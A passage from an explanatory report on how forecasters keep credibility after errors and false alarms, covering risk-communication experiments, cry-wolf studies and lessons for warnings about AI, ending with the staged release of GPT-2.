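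Wording had no clear effect on what people said they would do. In the volcano experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate a nearby city, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (definitely not). After the lava had gone further than expected, they imagined receiving the same forecast two years later and decided again. The average fell from 2.67 to 2.06, which means they became more willing to evacuate. The format of the forecast made no significant difference. In the flood and fire experiments, people offered to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, again with no overall effect of format. The evacuations were imaginary and disrupted nobody's life, which may have hidden a difference between formats. Still, the results suggest that people can think less of a forecaster and take the next forecast seriously.

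Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" did badly because it draws attention to the event not happening, while "a chance" draws attention to it happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind. People may also take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible. In other studies, participants looked at a chart of possible outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart.

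### When the advantage of numbers disappears

People might prefer numbers, or they might dislike a word that suggested the wrong outcome. The volcano, flood and fire experiments could not separate these explanations, because the unlikely event always happened. Collins and Mandel (2019) therefore tested both correct and wrong forecasts, at both high and low probabilities, in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*.

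Two experiments included 258 and 601 adults from the United States and Canada. A financial adviser forecast whether a company's shares would rise substantially over the next year. The adviser called this "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a probability (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). Participants imagined following the forecast, which meant buying the shares if the probability was high and not buying them if it was low. They then learned what had happened to the price and rated the forecast's accuracy, the blame or credit the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

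| Forecast and outcome | Which format kept more credibility | Size of the difference (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability, shares rose | Number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low probability, shares fell | Word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| High probability, shares fell | No significant difference | – |
| High probability, shares rose | No significant difference | – |

The sizes are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings typically vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The forecast's accuracy mattered more than its format. In the second experiment, correct forecasts averaged 5.5 on the combined credibility scale and wrong ones averaged 2.6.

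The number did not do better in every row, so a simple preference for numbers does not explain the pattern. Collins and Mandel attribute it to the advice people infer from a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy. "About a 25% chance" is more ambiguous, because an investor might think a one-in-four chance of a large profit is worth taking. The adviser who said "unlikely" therefore got more credit when not buying was right and more blame when it was wrong. At high probabilities, the word and the number both sounded like advice to buy, so they did equally well.

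The second experiment supports this explanation. Participants who read that a rise was "unlikely" thought the adviser had communicated a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while those who read "25%" thought the reverse. When Collins and Mandel asked people to translate "unlikely" into a percentage, the average answer was 48%. The word gave people a poor idea of the probability the adviser meant but a fairly clear idea of what the adviser wanted them to do.

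Collins and Mandel also calculated each forecast's numerical error. This error had almost no relation to credibility once they accounted for whether the forecast's implied advice matched the outcome. The test was coarse for the numerical forecasts, which were all off by either 25 or 75 percentage points. Still, it suggests that a good calibration score may do little for the credibility of a forecaster whose advice turned out badly.

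They recommend keeping forecasts separate from advice, with numbers for the forecast and a reasoned argument for the advice. A forecaster who warns at a low probability especially needs to do this, because the number alone may seem like a reason not to act.

### What this means for warnings that fail

Most of this evidence concerns events that happened after a forecaster had called them unlikely. These cases are close to missed events, such as a flood after an official had played down the risk. A failed warning is the opposite case, in which the forecaster warned of harm that never came.

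If the river authority says there is a 75% chance of a flood and the houses stay dry, Collins and Mandel's results suggest that it would have kept about as much credibility by saying "likely". In an earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), Jenkins, Harris and Lark also tested "likely" events that did not occur, and found that numbers helped only when the forecast probability was low.

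Now suppose the authority gives a 20% chance of a flood, advises people to leave, and no flood comes. Collins and Mandel would class the forecast as accurate because the more probable outcome happened. In their experiments, "unlikely" did better than the number in such cases. The adviser who used the word gained credit because it implied that people should do nothing, and doing nothing turned out well. The river authority told people to leave, and they paid for hotels they did not need, so the result is not a reason to use "unlikely" in warnings.

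None of these experiments put participants in that position. If Collins and Mandel are right that people mainly judge the advice, residents may be annoyed with the authority even if it clearly stated a 20% chance. The authority would then need to defend its decision to warn as well as its forecast, for example by comparing the cost of a night away with the loss from a flooded house. No experiment here shows how much that would help. Phrases that point towards the event, such as "a chance of flooding", are also untested after a failed warning.

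Forecasters still have good reasons to use numbers in warnings. Reviewers can score numerical forecasts, and readers who take "unlikely" to mean about 48% will make poor decisions. Numbers also protect trust in forecasters when a disaster they called unlikely happens. But the experiments give little reason to expect that numbers alone will protect trust after a false alarm.

### Showing uncertainty before the error

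Forecasters can also prepare people for errors by showing how wrong the forecast could be. Central banks often do this with a fan chart, which shows the most likely path of inflation as a line surrounded by shaded bands for other possible outcomes.

In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first compared six kinds of chart by showing them to 300 members of the British public and 75 people with expertise in economics or finance. Most people in both groups could find the central forecast on any of the charts. But when the chart showed only that forecast, half of the public assumed that there was little uncertainty, while the other half correctly answered that they could not tell. Fan charts did best overall at conveying both the forecast and the uncertainty.

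The team then ran an experiment with 1,600 people. Participants forecast inflation, saw the central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, learned that the bank had been wrong, and then saw its new forecast. They could revise their own forecasts after each step, and earned money for accuracy.

A forecast shown as a single line initially drew people slightly closer to the bank's view than a fan chart did. Once they had seen the error, they moved sharply away, especially if the error was large and took inflation further from its long-run trend. People who had seen a fan chart moved away less. The bank's new forecast brought people only part of the way back. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy because the bank gives up a little influence at first and loses less after an error.

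The bands in the experiment were accurate, so a 90% band contained 90% of outcomes. Real forecasters often don't know their uncertainty that well. If their bands are too narrow, outcomes will fall outside them more often than the chart implies, and the chart may then protect trust less.

Kreps and Kriner (2020) found a similar trade-off with COVID-19 projections in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, which reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could increase support in the short term, but news that scientists had reversed a projection could weaken that benefit or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. A forecaster who admits uncertainty may therefore lose some support immediately but lose less if the forecast proves wrong, which is more useful to someone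 who publishes many forecasts than to someone who publishes only one.

In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism from politicians also affected trust, and criticism from Democrats did more damage than criticism from Republicans. People may have taken the Democrats' criticism more seriously because they expected Democrats to defend the scientists. In that case, trust after a reversal depends partly on factors forecasters can't control.

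### How people weigh recent errors

Experiments on changing snow forecasts found that accuracy affected trust more than consistency did. In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) studied how people judge a forecaster from several years of accurate and inaccurate forecasts. They measured how much people used a central bank's forecast instead of asking how much they trusted the bank.

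Each participant first forecast the next quarter's inflation, then saw the bank's forecast and could revise their own. The measure is the share of the gap between the two forecasts that the participant closed:

share closed = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (bank's forecast − first forecast)

If someone expects 4% inflation, sees that the bank expects 2%, and revises their forecast to 3%, they have closed (3 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 50% of the gap. Someone who adopts the bank's forecast closes 100%, and someone who ignores it closes 0%.

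Before making a forecast, participants saw three years of the bank's past forecasts beside the actual inflation figures. In the main comparison, 516 Americans each saw three such histories. The bank's average error over the three years was the same in all of them, 0.83 percentage points, but the timing of the errors differed:

| History | Average error in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Share of the gap closed |
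|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 1.71 points | 0.65 | 0.13 | 64% |
| Steady | 0.83 points | 0.83 | 0.83 | 59% |
| Worsening | 0.13 points | 0.65 | 1.71 | 11% |

The difference between the improving and steady histories was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop to 11% was not. The pattern was similar when the bank had forecast too much inflation instead of too little, and when people forecast average inflation over the next three years.

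McMahon and Rholes conclude that a forecaster loses credibility faster than it can regain it. They estimate that participants based about 68% of their judgement on the latest year when the bank was improving and 98% when it was getting worse. If they had weighted every quarter equally, the share would have been a third.

Participants may have been right to rely on the recent record, because McMahon and Rholes designed the histories so that the bank's next error would be roughly as large as its errors in the latest year. A bank that had recently got worse was therefore about to make another poor forecast, and people had good reason to be wary of it.

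A low share can also come from people correcting the bank's forecast for its recent errors. In the worsening history, the bank had recently forecast too little inflation. Someone who expects 3% when the bank forecasts 2% might reason that the bank is usually about a point too low, so its forecast supports their own, and stay at 3%. They would have closed none of the gap despite paying close attention to the forecast.

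McMahon and Rholes repeated the analysis, assuming that people correct for the bank's average error over all three years. The shares became 28% for the improving bank and 16% for the worsening one. The difference was still statistically significant, but much smaller than the original one between 64% and 11%. However, this adjustment assumes that people give the three years equal weight, which conflicts with the main finding.

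The claim that credibility returns slowly depends heavily on the same adjustment. Without it, people closed 64% of the gap for the improving bank and 71% for a bank that had been excellent for all three years, so one excellent year had repaired most of the damage. With the adjustment, the figures were about 26% and 77%, which suggests that recovery was far from complete. The participants also never followed one bank as it lost and regained their confidence. The evidence that people give most weight to recent errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how long recovery takes.

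Financial markets provide some support from outside the laboratory. McMahon and Rholes studied 72 Bank of England inflation reports from 1997 to 2015. Yields on British government bonds moved more around a report's publication when the Bank's forecasts had been more accurate than usual over the previous three quarters. This is consistent with investors paying more attention to a forecaster with a good recent record, although other differences between those periods could also contribute.

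McMahon and Rholes issued the study as a discussion paper in December 2023. EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, listed no journal version in March 2025.

### Explaining the errors afterwards

McMahon and Rholes also tested what a bank could say after a bad year. Another group of participants saw the worsening history last, and this time a written message accompanied the bank's new forecast. Some saw only a general description of how a central bank works, which mentioned that forecasts are never perfect. The others saw the same description with more information. The table gives the extra share of the gap that they closed, compared with people who saw only the general description:

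| What the message added | Extra share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Recent forecasts were too low, and inflation will probably fall next quarter | 30 percentage points |
| The same, plus: the pandemic was the cause, and the bank did better than other forecasters | 28 |
| The same, plus: the pandemic was the cause, and the bank did worse than other forecasters | 23 |
| The same, plus: the bank kept interest rates too low for too long, and did better than other forecasters | 21 |
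| The same, plus: the bank kept interest rates too low for too long, and did worse than other forecasters | 21 |

All five messages helped, and the shortest did at least as well as any other. The gains are large compared with the 11% of the gap that people closed for the worsening bank in the main comparison. But people who read only the general description closed less of the gap than people who saw the same history with no message, so the gain over saying nothing is smaller than the table suggests. An organisation that responds to an error with a paragraph about its mission may do itself harm.

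McMahon and Rholes attribute the 30-point gain to repeating the outlook in words, since the number was already on the chart. In the same message, the bank said openly that its forecasts had been too low. Participants could have seen this for themselves, but they may have trusted the bank more for admitting it. The experiment can't separate the two effects because no message contained only one of them.

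The effect of admitting worse performance than other forecasters is uncertain. In the main results, participants who read such an admission still closed 23 or 21 points more of the gap than those who read only the general description. According to the paper's introduction, the admission cancels the benefit of the message, but this claim rests on the analysis that adjusts for the bank's average error. In that analysis, messages with a favourable comparison scored about 44 and those with an unfavourable one about 10. The effect may be serious, but the evidence for it depends on an assumption about how participants corrected the bank's forecast.

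Blaming the pandemic did not work detectably better than blaming the bank's own interest rates, but the estimates are imprecise. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, blaming outside events could still be better by up to about 15 points. Keeping interest rates too low is also a policy mistake, and people might react differently to a forecaster who admits entering data wrongly or ignoring a colleague's warning.

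*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies of self-criticism, with 702 participants in total. People rated researchers who criticised their own work and planned to improve it as more trustworthy and credible. In the second study, most of this difference came from lower ratings of researchers who showed no self-criticism. People also thought better of researchers who committed to reforms and worse of those who rejected reforms.

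These results suggest that scientists are too afraid of admitting mistakes, but the findings may not apply fully to warnings. The participants had not spent money or left home because of the researcher's work. People who did so because of a warning may care more about what they lost than about whether the apology was honest.

### What a correction notice should contain

Together, the experiments favour a short, specific notice. Forecasters should repeat the original claim, including its number and deadline, and state plainly whether the event happened. They should then give their current estimate, because people who have just learned of an error still need to know what to expect. The message that worked best in the central-bank experiment also included such an estimate.

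In the notice, forecasters should state any mistake and what they have changed as a result. They should also explain the cause, even though doing so made no clear difference to credibility, because other people may have used the faulty figure in their own work. If the cause is still uncertain, they should say so and promise a later explanation, as USGS did when it cancelled the false Nevada earthquake alert.

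Here is a draft for an invented organisation that had warned about fraud with AI-generated voices:

> This notice reports the outcome of our March warning about cloned-voice fraud and corrects an error in it. On 1 March we gave a 20% chance that criminals using AI-cloned voices would steal more than £10 million from British bank customers in a single month by 31 August. We advised banks to phone customers back before approving large transfers. The forecast losses did not happen. Banks reported losses of £3 million in the worst month. Four large banks took our advice, but we cannot tell how much fraud this prevented. Our 20% was also too high because we had counted some fraud reports twice. Without that mistake, we would have said 12%. We now give a 10% chance that losses will exceed £10 million in a single month between 1 September and 28 February, down from 12% because losses were lower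 over the summer. We still advise banks to phone customers back, because the calls cost little compared with the losses they could prevent. We now check all fraud reports for duplicates before using them. We will publish the outcome of the new forecast by 31 March. The original warning is still on our website, with a link to this notice.

The draft gives the probability and the advice in separate sentences, each with its own justification, so a reader can see that the advice did not depend on fraud being likely. It also separates the correction (20% to 12%) from the revision (12% to 10%). The sentence about the four banks says that the warning may have reduced the harm, but does not use this as an excuse.

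The draft does not compare the organisation with other forecasters. Publishing only favourable comparisons will mislead readers, even though they might help the organisation's reputation. It would be better to publish a regular table of every forecaster's results, good or bad, and leave comparisons out of individual notices.

Each experiment tested only one or two of these elements, and none tested a complete notice about AI. An organisation with enough subscribers could test one by randomly sending each subscriber one of two versions. It could ask readers for their estimates before and after they see its next forecast, then compare how much of the gap between their first estimate and the forecast each group closes. The better version should also leave readers with accurate estimates, since a persuasive notice can increase their reliance on a poor forecaster.

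If the organisation made no mistake, it should delete the paragraph about duplicate reports, the sentence about checking for them and the word "correction" in the title. It should still say that the event did not happen, but it has no forecasting error to apologise for.

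## What false alarms do to the response to later warnings

Forecasters have a reason to warn less often if false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Studies of this cry-wolf effect disagree, partly because they measure different things. Together, they suggest that false alarms weaken the response somewhat, but people also react strongly to how likely the current danger seems.

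The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea in laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In the simplest, he threatened people with something unpleasant, cancelled the threat, and looked at how much fear they showed when he threatened them again. In later experiments, he gave people a task or a way to protect themselves. Breznitz considered the effects relatively strong and reliable. But he used intense threats, which make a general effect easier to distinguish from differences between personalities. His results are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in everyday life. A drop in fear also doesn't necessarily change behaviour, since a calm person can still take shelter.

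### Tornado warnings

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that a similar tornado would cause 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared whether they measured the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

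These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer how people responded to warnings, rather than observing the responses directly. They adjusted for other differences between tornadoes but may have missed some. For example, storms that are hard for forecasters to read on radar may also be hard for residents to see coming, which would produce more false alarms and more deaths in the same places.

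Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, usually within a month, and completed 804 interviews. They compared people's answers with the official false alarm ratio for each county over about three years. Where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) were about 18% lower. If 70% of people act in one county, about 66% would act in a similar county with a ratio 10 points higher. The odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

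Other differences between households mattered at least as much as false alarms. People without a family emergency plan were less likely to act than people with one, by as much as Trainor and colleagues would expect if the share of warnings that were false alarms rose by almost 40 percentage points.

Trainor and colleagues believed they had found the first direct statistical link between false alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution". Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. The study covered just 17 events, and everyone interviewed after an event had faced the same storm and lived under the same false alarm ratio. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to violent EF4 tornadoes, and the analysis did not adjust for these differences. A county's ratio included the year of the event, so a false alarm could raise the ratio while also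 giving residents less reason to shelter. Part of the apparent effect could therefore come from differences between events.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such link in a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people there took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. This may be because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones and also take shelter more often.

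*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) studied trust as a link between warning errors and people's behaviour. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more mistakes trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The researchers compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the warnings and tornadoes in their area. Distrust could also affect these impressions, since people who already dislike a forecaster may remember more of its errors.

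A chain like this can be real at every step and still produce a weak effect overall. Suppose that actual errors correlate with perceived errors at 0.3, perceived errors with trust at 0.3, and trust with action at 0.3. If errors affect action only through this chain, their correlation with action is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Even a survey of 4,000 people could easily miss a correlation that small. So Ripberger and colleagues could be right about trust even though Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio.

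Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of repeated hurricane evacuation orders found no cry-wolf effect, according to Trainor and colleagues, even though false alarms should try people's patience more for hurricanes than for tornadoes, because leaving home is a much greater burden than going to the cellar. Many residents in such studies decide mainly from their own circumstances, and may think that an official order takes little account of them. An earlier false alarm can't do much to change whether people obey an order if they weren't relying on orders anyway.

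### An experiment with false alarms

Field studies can't assign people to accurate or inaccurate warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, did so with 388 students, and analysed the results of 354. Each student managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students got advice from a computer. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the probability at which it recommended salt:

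| Computer recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarm ratio | Missed freezes | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score measures how much the advice influenced students. A score of 1.00 means that students who saw the advice did what it recommended no more often than students who never saw it.

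Students trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less when the computer recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing instead of 20%. They also made more expensive decisions, so they were not simply ignoring bad advice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate. The false alarm ratio differed by only four percentage points between the two groups. Students may have reacted more to the number of recommendations than to the ratio, since a computer that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 gives them little information.

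Some students saw the probability of freezing beside the advice, which helped more in this experiment than warning less often. With the computer's threshold at the correct 20%, seeing the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. That saving closed nearly half the gap between these students and a perfect decision-maker. Trust also rose, but by an amount that could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms but made no significant difference to students who saw only the advice.

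### Missed events

The last row of the table shows a drawback of issuing fewer warnings to protect trust. With a 40% threshold, students received the fewest false alarms and trusted the forecasts most on average, but the advice no longer influenced their decisions. The computer gave no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. It advised against salting on 45 nights, so much of the disobedience was probably students salting anyway.

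*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) examined false alarms and missed events separately. In an online experiment, members of the British public faced ten imaginary seasons. At the start of each, they received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if the chance was 60% or more. They then said how much they would pay for protection. For nine seasons, some people received accurate probabilities, others forecasts that produced many false alarms, and others forecasts that produced many missed events. In the tenth season, everyone received accurate forecasts.

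People who had experienced many false alarms offered less for protection after a warning (a cry-wolf effect), but behaved normally when there was no warning. People who had experienced many missed events offered more for protection in both cases. Their higher offers without a warning are what one would expect if they no longer trusted the absence of a warning to mean they were safe. All these effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability. But after a warning, people with a history of missed events paid less attention to that probability, so they were more likely to spend too much on a modest risk.

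The extra spending after a warning is surprising, because warnings in the missed-event group had been the least reliable. By design, more than 80% were false, compared with 57% in the group with many false alarms and 28% in the group with accurate forecasts. But people in the missed-event group saw only one or two warnings in nine seasons, while extreme weather arrived without a warning in almost half the seasons. They seem to have learned more from the losses than from the false alarm ratio.

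Missed events can lower trust and raise precautions at the same time. Ripberger and colleagues found that perceived false alarms and perceived missed events both reduced trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that spending on protection rose after missed events. Both results are bad for the forecaster, because people who no longer trust that the absence of a warning means they are safe will take precautions on days when they don't need them, and may stop consulting the forecast altogether.

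### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The largest study of actual behaviour, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023), tracked how far people moved in the minutes before and after more than 3,000 local air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. It used anonymous location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of Ukraine's connected population.

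At first people moved quickly after an alert, but by July to September the response was much weaker. Van Dijcke and colleagues considered whether people had found shelter closer by, such as a basement or an inside room. Early in the war, the altitude of phones dropped after an alert as people went underground, but later it hardly changed. The response also declined among people at least 100 metres from home, who couldn't have been sheltering in their own hallways.

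The researchers then tested whether false alarms explained the falling response by dividing alerts into two groups according to how often recent alerts in the area had been false. If people were learning from false alarms, those in areas with more reliable alerts should have kept responding. But the response fell by a similar amount in both groups, whether the researchers looked back over 14 days, 7 days or 3.

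Later in the war, the response did fall further in places that had spent more hours under alert in the previous three weeks. Van Dijcke and colleagues call this alert fatigue. It differs from the cry-wolf effect because even accurate warnings can cause it. More accurate alerts would reduce a cry-wolf effect, but reducing fatigue might require fewer or shorter alerts.

The study doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. It compared only areas above and below the median, and Ukrainians may not consider an alert false just because nothing exploded nearby, since the missile may have hit another town or air defences may have shot it down. Areas with long alerts may also differ from others in ways that affect how people respond.

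Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45% of the number that occurred. They also estimate that people would have avoided 8 to 15% of the casualties that did occur if they had kept responding as they did at the start. These estimates depend on the relationship between movement and casualties early in the war, so they are much less certain than the decline in movement itself.

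People who had grown used to alerts reacted more strongly when the government also announced credible intelligence about Russian plans, such as around Independence Day. Their response to local alerts on those days was about 50% stronger than to similar alerts on other days in the same period. People may have been more nervous on those days anyway, but the result suggests that fatigue had not made them indifferent.

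The phone data cover only the first months of the war. Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms* puts the average time under alert at about 4,000 hours over four years, or nearly three hours a day. People's habits could have changed a great deal since September 2022.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between official false alarms and the ones people notice. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The interviews followed recent storms, which may have made warnings seem more accurate than usual. People also meant different things by "false alarm". About 41% described it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35%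 as a warning issued without good reason, and 7% as a test or an equipment fault. Someone who counts only warnings issued without good reason will miss most of the Weather Service's false alarms.

This makes the main result of Trainor and colleagues harder to explain. If false alarms change behaviour by making people sceptical, people's impression of the false alarm ratio should predict what they do better than the actual ratio does, but only the actual ratio predicted it. People may learn from false alarms without being able to describe what they have learned, or the counties with high ratios may differ in some other way. Lim, Liu and Egnoto also found that people's impressions were unrelated to the actual ratio, but in their surveys the actual ratio did not predict behaviour.

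Researchers also measure the response in different ways. Telling an interviewer that one would shelter from a hypothetical tornado takes no effort, so stated intentions may hide or exaggerate a cry-wolf effect. Asking only whether someone took shelter can miss a delay. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* quotes a resident of Carnation, a town with repeated false sirens, who expected to panic at the next one but wait to find out if it was real. She might then count as having responded, although waiting could be fatal in a real emergency. Her account is only an anecdote, but phone data like those from Ukraine could detect such hesitation.

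How much people lose by responding probably matters too, because they have more reason to resent a false alarm that cost them a week's wages than one that took ten minutes. The evidence for this is weak. Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect for expensive evacuations, while LeClerc and Joslyn found one in a game with imaginary money and a small cash prize. Some losses are also hard to measure. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, mentions that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish, and cites research that found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress after Hawaii's false missile alert.

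The same note advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened. It states that people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning, and that repeated false alarms have a different effect from a single one. This is plausible, since many people in the tornado interviews distinguished reasonable warnings from baseless ones. But how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action.

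Explaining the general policy may help less than explaining a particular mistake. In another version of the salting task, some students read how the cost-loss rule produced the computer's advice, and others read that following the advice would save money in the long run. Neither explanation improved their decisions or their trust. A forecaster who defends a false alarm by describing the cost-loss rule may therefore fail to persuade people, even though the argument is correct.

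### What carries over to warnings about AI

None of these studies tested warnings about AI. Their participants mostly received many similar warnings from one source and learned the outcome within hours or days, or within a few minutes in the experiments. Warnings about advanced AI are rarer, their outcomes take longer to emerge and are less clear, and other experts often contradict them in public.

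Some findings should carry over to warnings about AI, at least in direction. The gap between a forecaster's actual record and people's impression of it is probably even wider for AI. Residents misjudged the accuracy of tornado warnings in their own county, although they could see the weather for themselves. Most people who hear a warning about AI have no record to consult and no direct experience of the outcome, so they will depend on whichever failures or successes journalists and critics repeat, and an accurate record that nobody sees will do little for a forecaster's credibility.

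Missed events should also affect how people respond to later warnings. If an AI developer keeps quiet about a dangerous capability to avoid a false alarm, and criminals then use it, people will have reason to doubt the developer's later reassurances. The experiments suggest that they may also demand precautions against capabilities that pose little risk. Silence therefore isn't a safe way to preserve trust, though nobody in this field has measured how the effect of one serious missed event compares with that of several false alarms.

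Forecasters also have good reason to publish a probability beside their advice. Probabilities helped students make better decisions about salting roads, and the British participants continued to respond to them after many errors. But these people saw a series of outcomes and could learn from them what a 20% chance meant. A reader who sees one forecast of a 20% chance of an AI disaster can't learn this way, so the benefit may be smaller.

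Alert fatigue could also affect AI warnings, because it doesn't require people to know which warnings were false. If a company attaches the same serious warning to every new model, customers may stop reading it, even if the warning is justified every time. The Ukrainian evidence applies only loosely to AI warnings, because air-raid alerts interrupt people, who are expected to move at once, whereas most people can ignore a warning about AI from the beginning.

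The public's patience with tornado warnings is a much less reliable guide to how people will respond to AI warnings. Americans often respond to tornado warnings even though about three in four are false, but they also see tornado damage every year. A forecaster who warns of an unprecedented AI catastrophe has no earlier correct warnings to offset the false alarms. If the forecaster has made only three warnings, one failure is a third of their record. But the lack of clear outcomes could protect a forecaster, because supporters can say for years that the event is still coming. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger or weaker for AI than for tornadoes.

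It is also unclear whose credibility a false alarm about AI would damage. The National Weather Service is the official source of US tornado warnings, so its errors mostly affect trust in its own later warnings. Warnings about AI come from many sources, so people may blame only the person who made a failed prediction, or they may decide that everyone who worries about AI exaggerates. In the second case, careful forecasters would lose credibility because of other people's false alarms, and avoiding false alarms themselves would protect them only partly.

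The people who must act on a warning also differ in their incentives and expertise. A household has little to gain from persuading itself that a tornado isn't coming. A company that would have to delay a product, or a government that fears falling behind a rival, has a strong reason to remember false alarms and forget accurate warnings. Such organisations may also employ specialists who can examine the evidence for a warning instead of relying on the forecaster's reputation. Incentives and expertise therefore work in opposite directions, and surveys of households can't show which has the stronger effect.

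Researchers could test some of this fairly cheaply. They could show people an AI warning that failed, then a new warning from either the same organisation or a different one, and measure how far each group changes its estimate of the risk. Comparing these groups with people who saw no failed warning would show how much credibility each organisation had lost. They could repeat the test with officials and company managers, and add a probability or an explanation to some warnings. The experiment would measure changes in belief over a few minutes, so it could not show whether a government would still act on a warning several years after an earlier one had failed.

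## AI warnings that came late, weaker or not at all

Until someone runs such experiments, the evidence on failed AI warnings is mostly individual cases. The five discussed first are well known because each warning seemed to fail in some way, so we can't use them to estimate what share of AI warnings are false alarms. They are more useful for working out which part of a warning went wrong and how the people who issued it responded.

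### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such a system: to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It gave no probability or date for any of them. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It knew other groups could build a similar model, but hoped to give researchers time to think about the consequences.

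GPT-2 could write a page of coherent text, which was unusual at the time. But even on familiar topics, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and shared the biggest ones early with selected research partners. The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the values it learns in training:

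| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people surveyed by Cornell University rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72), so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

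Holding GPT-2 back probably explains only part of the lack of misuse. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, though some also released theirs in stages. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't reliable enough to be worth misusing.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and had since moved to Anthropic, reviewed its warnings in his newsletter, *Import AI*, in June 2024 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He wrote that all the misuses listed in the announcement had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. He added that the most disruptive use had been low-quality text written to make money, which was not on the list.

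Two of the four listed misuses have become easier to recognise, more than seven years after the warning. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published some of this work.

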